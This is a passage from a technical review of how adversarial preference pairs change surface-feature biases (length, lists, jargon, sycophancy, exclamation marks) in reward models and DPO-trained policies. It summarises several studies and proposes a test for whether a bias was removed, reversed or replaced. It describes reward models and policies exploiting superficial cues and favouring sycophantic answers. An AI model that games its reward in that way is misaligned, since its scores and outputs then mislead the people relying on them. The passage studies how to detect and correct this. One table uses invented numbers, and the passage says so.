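A policy trained on clean pairs may learn to favour long answers. Adding adversarial pairs may then weaken that preference, turn it into a preference for short answers, or replace it with reliance on another surface feature, such as bullet points.

Comparing equally good answers that differ in only one feature is the clearest way to tell whether the bias was removed or replaced. Suppose people pick the longer answer half the time when only length differs, and the answer with bullet points half the time when only bullet points differ. The next table uses invented numbers to show how often a model might prefer each feature.

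| Result of training | Prefers the longer answer | Prefers bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs only | 70% | 50% |
| Length bias shrinks | 55% | 50% |
| Length bias reverses | 30% | 50% |
| Bullet points take its place | 55% | 70% |

The last row would look like a success in a study that measured only length. Testing only whether the model rejects long, bad answers would also miss the reversal, because a model biased against long answers rejects those too.

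### From reward models to the implicit reward

Much of the evidence comes from reward models. DPO uses the same loss with the implicit reward as the score, so a policy can learn the same shortcuts as a reward model.

Other parts of the results carry over less well. Researchers usually debias a reward model that has already learned a bias. The implicit reward has no earlier bias to correct, and in a mixed run both kinds of pair train it from the first step. The implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, so length affects it more directly than it affects a reward model's single score.

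A reward model only ranks existing responses, whereas DPO trains a policy that writes its own. When DPO makes a verbose response less probable, the lost probability may go to text that appears in neither response of the pair. Results from reward models therefore show whether such pairs can change a preference between two given responses, but they are weaker evidence about what a policy will write.

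### Rewriting rejected responses to carry a known bias

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five biases: length (padding), structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). To measure each bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so GPT-4o's own habits appear in both. People judged 100 pairs for each bias, with three judgements per pair.

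Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Its target is the rate at which people prefer that version. This need not be 50 per cent, because a list, for example, can make an answer easier to use. People preferred the longer version in 33.7 per cent of pairs, while four reward models preferred it in 60.1 per cent on average. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5 per cent. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of the majority of people. It averaged 39.4 per cent.

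All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5 per cent of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one contained jargon. The imbalance for jargon is small, so the reward models seem to have amplified it.

To correct each bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the reward models on the edited pairs. For structure and jargon, they also added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, to limit the shift away from normal data. The mixture weight at this stage was therefore 0.75 for those two biases and 1 for the other three. The table gives the changes in percentage points,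 with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Bias | Generated pairs | Ordinary pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | 0 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | 250 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | 0 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 750 | 250 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
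| Sycophancy | 500 | 0 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all the improvement in miscalibration. The skew for length fell to about 45 per cent, which is still above the human rate.

The results for structure and sycophancy look like overcorrection, though both are within the margin of error. The reward models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often, so any reduction moved them further from human preferences. Developers may well want a model to favour sycophantic answers less often than people do. But the recipe always puts the feature on the rejected side, so nothing in the generated pairs limits the correction, and the linear model predicts that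 the bias will reverse in that case.

The reward models' new skew towards jargon, about 22 per cent, nearly matches the human rate, but the models still disagreed with people on at least a third of pairs. Miscalibration had started above 50 per cent and fell by 17 points. Two judges who favoured jargon at those rates and otherwise chose independently would also disagree on about a third of pairs. The reward models apparently learned how often to prefer jargon without learning which pairs people prefer it in.

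Training against any single bias hardly affected general ability, as measured by average scores on RewardBench. When Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, all three skews fell, and the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9 per cent. They do not compare training with and without the ordinary pairs, so their results don't show whether those pairs helped.

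These measurements could have missed a new bias that replaced the old one. GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response in the training pairs and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's rewriting. The test compares two GPT-4o rewrites, so this penalty would cancel out. That makes the fall in skew more credible, but it also means the test would not detect one of the most likely replacements. Training against one feature may also affect others. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled headings and the specific one is prose. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report whether training against vagueness changed the preference for structure.

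### Finding the bias before correcting it

A list of biases drawn up in advance may omit the ones that matter. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. To check an explanation, a second model adds the behaviour described to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first response's score rises and the second's falls.

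To find biases, He and colleagues look at pairs where the reward model disagreed with people and keep only the behaviours that pass this check in those pairs. In fifty pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they found six biases: padding, polished or prestigious wording, repeating the user's details, adding related topics, assertive phrasing, and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

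GPT-4o then adds one of these behaviours to a rejected response from Skywork. A separate call to GPT-4o keeps the pair only if the chosen response is still better and only the rejected response has the behaviour. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of the initial 3,000 pairs (500 per behaviour) passed this check and a length filter. For two other reward models, FsfairX and a small Skywork model, 811 and 528 pairs passed.

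He and colleagues mixed the generated pairs with ordinary ones in equal numbers (a mixture weight of 0.5). As a control, they trained the same reward models on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial cues, and JudgeBench tests general judging ability.

| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
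|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.22 | 62.59 | 58.57 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.77 | 65.13 | 59.43 |
| FsfairX | Half generated | 77.84 | 70.41 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.22 | 69.04 | 63.51 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary pairs | 76.22 | 70.10 | 61.60 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Half generated | 78.70 | 74.54 | 62.18 |
| Skywork 1.7B | None | 76.94 | 75.77 | 70.69 |
| Skywork 1.7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.56 | 76.36 | 71.47 |
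| Skywork 1.7B | Half generated | 77.97 | 76.64 | 70.29 |

In the control, ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 71 per cent of each model's gain on RewardHackBench. The generated pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B over ordinary pairs alone. For the Skywork model they added less than half a point on either test, which could easily be noise.

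RewardHackBench also has categories broader than the behaviours in the generated pairs, and these give a partial view of side effects. The Skywork model's sycophancy score fell from 79.52 to 77.14. Training on ordinary pairs lowered it slightly more, so the generated pairs probably did not cause the drop. In the style category, the mixture did no better than ordinary pairs for any of the three models, although several of the added behaviours concern style.

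*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases in four groups. Seven concern the surface of a response, such as length, citations, formatting and emotional tone. Two concern the surrounding context, such as a claim that most people favour one answer. The others concern the order of the responses and cues about gender and race. The researchers sampled 500 human-labelled pairs per bias, altered them to introduce the cue, and used a strong model to remove any pair in which the alteration had changed which response was better. The bias metric counts only pairs that the judge got right before the alteration, to separate bias from a failure to spot an error.

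Zhou and colleagues also train judges on rejected responses that carry these biases. They use reinforcement learning for judges that write out a verdict and contrastive learning for judges that output a score, and report that both reduce bias while largely preserving general ability. The benchmark and the training use the same taxonomy of biases, so the results are mainly evidence about biases that the training targeted. Most of the benchmark's published examples also put the biasing cue on the wrong answer. In one, the correct response says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one cites an impressive-sounding reference for the opposite. A judge that had learned to penalise citations would pass that test, as would one that ignored them.

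### Traces of the generator

An adversarial generator can unintentionally introduce a new bias. Suppose bold headings appear in 70 per cent of the rejected responses it writes but in only 20 per cent of the chosen responses. A policy can then match many of the preference labels by making bold headings less likely.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for how well such a guess works. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have some trait $f$. The guess prefers the response with the trait and tosses a coin when both or neither have it. If $P_{10}$ is the probability that only the chosen response has the trait and $P_{01}$ the probability that only the rejected one does, the guess is right with probability

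$$\text{Acc}_f = P_{10} + \tfrac12\,(1 - P_{10} - P_{01}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(P_{10} - P_{01}).$$

Responses in pairs where both have the trait add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $P_{10} - P_{01} = p_c - p_r$. If that difference is negative, the opposite guess works better. The accuracy of the better guess is therefore

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

For the bold headings this is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5$, so the trait alone predicts the label 75 per cent of the time. The derivation above does not require the paper's assumption that the two responses are generated independently. It therefore also applies to adversarial pairs, where many rejected responses are edits of the chosen one.

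As in the linear model, more pairs from the same two sources do not help. An average over all prompts can also hide the problem. If a generator overuses bold headings in maths by 60 percentage points and underuses them in programming by the same amount, the trait predicts the label 80 per cent of the time within each subject, but no better than chance overall if the two subjects are equally common.

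The same reasoning applies to a mixture of clean and adversarial pairs. Suppose that 40 per cent of chosen responses and 30 per cent of rejected ones in the clean pairs have bold headings. The difference in the mixture is $0.1(1-\lambda) - 0.5\lambda$, which is zero when $\lambda$ is one-sixth. But if all the adversarial pairs are maths problems and all the clean ones are ordinary chat, bold headings still predict the label 75 per cent of the time in maths, and the policy can learn to avoid them there and favour them in chat.

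He and colleagues' filter produces the most extreme case because it requires the behaviour in every rejected response and in no chosen one. This means $p_c = 0$ and $p_r = 1$, so the behaviour predicts every label in the generated pairs. If it predicts labels no better than chance in the ordinary pairs, it predicts 75 per cent of them correctly in an equal mix of the two. The signal is deliberately strong to counter an existing bias, but it can also teach a model to avoid the behaviour where it would be useful.

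*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests a simpler source of traces, a fixed pair of generators. It keeps the prompts of an existing preference dataset but replaces all the responses, with a larger model writing every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family writing every rejected one. In the original dataset, many models wrote the responses and a language-model judge ranked them. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model gained 4.80 points over four benchmarks when trained on the original data. With the replacement data, its average change across five pairs of generators was −0.14 points, and only the two pairs of Qwen models raised the score.

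Policies trained on a fixed pair of generators gained less in ability than those trained on the original data, but their implicit rewards scored the chosen response above the rejected one much more often, a difference of about 27 per cent. Learning a shortcut would produce this pattern, but other factors may explain part of the gap. A language-model judge makes mistakes, which limit how well any policy can fit its labels, and some of the fixed pairs combined models of very different quality.

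Surface features were available as shortcuts. With the Qwen and Gemma generators, the chosen response was longer in 81 to 87 per cent of pairs, compared with 55 per cent in the original data. Responses from the OLMo generators differed little in length but still gave poor results, so the researchers looked at formatting on GSM8K problems. A classifier given only 11 features, such as bullet points and the marks that set off a final answer, ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83 per cent of the time for one pair of OLMo generators, and every time for another pair of generators picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

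If traces cause the damage, using responses from more generators should reduce it. The researchers sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. Without using a judge, they took each chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table gives the average gain across seven benchmarks, in points, with the gain on IFEval in brackets.

| Model trained | One pair of generators (average) | Nine generators | Original data with a judge |
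|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 (+2.30) | +1.45 (+6.36) | +3.18 (+9.23) |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 (+2.66) | +2.00 (+8.63) | +3.83 (+12.11) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 (−0.05) | +0.54 (+9.11) | +2.64 (+13.67) |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 (+0.96) | +0.06 (+2.28) | +0.52 (+3.12) |

More generators helped three of the four models, but nearly all of the improvement is in instruction following. Going from one pair to nine generators changed the average over the other six benchmarks by about +0.4 points for each of the two smallest models, −1.1 for Qwen1.5-4B and −0.3 for Mistral-7B. The nine generators also differ from the earlier ones in quality, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone.

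These experiments show that a shortcut existed and that the policies behaved as if they used it, but not that the traits appeared in the trained policies' writing. The researchers considered it impractical to intervene on the features directly, because the relevant ones vary between subjects and nobody can list them in advance.

Using several adversaries may not solve the problem for adversarial pairs. In the nine-generator data, the middle tier wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected ones in others, so a trait of those models did not always go with the same label. Adversaries, however, write only rejected responses, so if several share a habit, such as a confident tone, pooling them leaves that habit as predictive of rejection as before.

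Generated text can instead appear among both the chosen and the rejected responses. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) start from single responses that either meet or fail a criterion and generate a counterpart with the opposite status. A second model must confirm the result with the two responses in both orders. If the original fails the criterion, the generated response is the better one. In the example of bold headings, a generator that wrote the chosen response in a quarter of its pairs would lower the trait's accuracy from 75 to 62.5 per cent. If it wrote the chosen response in half of them, the trait would predict no better than chance. Zangooei and colleagues trained judges by supervised fine-tuning and measured accuracy rather than surface biases, so the benefit for DPO remains a prediction.

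### Shorter answers with more exclamation marks

The most direct evidence that one bias replaces another comes from policies trained with DPO on corrected labels. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had reward models choose the best and worst of five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They then trained Gemma-2-9B on these pairs and counted surface features in its answers to test questions.

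Two existing corrections for length were compared. One subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character. The other uses regression to estimate how much of the reward depends on length and subtracts that part. Neither adds adversarial pairs, but both change which response counts as chosen, so they alter the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses, much as adversarial pairs can.

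| Reward model | Length correction | Mean length (characters) | Exclamation marks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: before DPO | – | 1,323 | 0.42 |
| GRM | None | 1,538 | 0.50 |
| GRM | Penalty per character | 1,194 | 0.66 |
| GRM | Regression | 1,446 | 0.62 |
| FsfairX | None | 1,612 | 0.24 |
| FsfairX | Penalty per character | 1,346 | 0.24 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 1,289 | 0.20 |

All three outcomes appear here. With GRM, the regression removed less than half of the length that DPO had added, so the bias shrank. The penalty made answers shorter than they were before any DPO, so the bias reversed relative to the starting model. Both corrections also increased the number of exclamation marks. Because the answers were shorter, the density of exclamation marks rose even more, by about 70 per cent under the penalty. With FsfairX, exclamation marks stayed level or fell.

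This kind of replacement is hard to predict from the training data. With GRM, the chosen response had more exclamation marks in 67.6 per cent of the pairs where the counts differed. The penalty lowered that share to 59.0 per cent, yet the trained policy used more exclamation marks. A correlation between length and exclamation marks could produce this, as leakage does in the linear model, but Shinoda and colleagues do not test an explanation. The effect is also small, about one extra mark per six answers, and they do not report the spread between runs.

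Their own method substitutes typical values for the activity of neurons that track length and four other surface features. Under GRM it avoided the side effect, leaving exclamation marks at 0.49, but removed little of the length bias, shortening answers only from 1,538 to 1,511 characters.

### Who measured features they had not targeted

Only the comparison by Shinoda and colleagues counted untargeted features in the text that trained policies wrote.

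| Study | What it trained | What the training targeted | Untargeted surface features measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Reward models | Five named biases | None reported |
| He and colleagues | Reward models | Behaviours found by the explainer | Broad benchmark categories |
| Zhou and colleagues | Judges | Biases from a 12-part taxonomy | Benchmark uses the same taxonomy |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Policies, with DPO | Nothing specific | Length and 11 formatting features, in training data only |
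| Shinoda and colleagues (the two length corrections) | Policies, with DPO | Length | Paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text |

The tests of ties and of style-debiased DPO have the same gap. None of the studies in the table varied the mixture weight, so none could show where a shrinking bias begins to reverse.

### A test that separates the outcomes

A sufficient test needs policies trained at several mixture weights, including zero, because a bias may shrink at one weight and reverse at a higher one, and a bias toward another feature may replace it at both. One further run should replace the adversarial pairs with extra ordinary ones, as He and colleagues did in their control.

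Before training, developers can calculate $p_c - p_r$ for many surface features, separately for clean and adversarial pairs and for each type of prompt. The features with large differences in adversarial pairs are the most likely to replace the original bias. A classifier that uses all the features together can reveal combinations that checking each feature separately would miss.

After training, the basic measurement uses tied response pairs that differ in one feature, targeted or not. The share of pairs in which the policy's implicit reward favours the feature should move toward the human rate for the original bias and stay the same for every other feature. With 100 pairs per feature, this share is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and halving the uncertainty takes 400 pairs. If 20 features are tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one will probably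 seem to change by chance, so any apparent replacement needs checking on fresh prompts.

Test pairs of right and wrong answers should come in two versions, one with the right answer longer and one with it shorter, and likewise for other features. A policy that has stopped relying on length will do about equally well on both versions, while one whose bias has reversed will do worse on the version that used to be easier. A test in which the wrong answer is always longer cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

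To check whether the policy relies on generator traces, developers need to test it on wrong answers from a model that contributed nothing to training. This shows whether the policy can recognise mistakes in an unfamiliar style. Having the training adversary write correct answers is even more revealing. In the coat problem, developers could pair a correct £75 solution by the adversary with a wrong £80 solution by another model. A policy that has learned to apply percentages will favour £75, while one that has learned to avoid the adversary's style may favour £80.

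Developers also need to count features in the policy's own answers, because the implicit reward can rank two given texts correctly while the policy writes something unlike either. The counts should be per answer and per thousand characters. Under GRM, for example, the length penalty reduced bold markers per answer from 21.2 to 18.3, but the answers shrank by a larger proportion, so the number of bold markers per thousand characters rose.

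No list will include every feature. Developers can search for the missing ones by training a new adversary against the finished policy's implicit reward, much as Bukharin and colleagues attacked their reward model again after retraining it. If the new attacks exploit a feature that the policy trained at $\lambda = 0$ ignored, the mixture has introduced a new bias.
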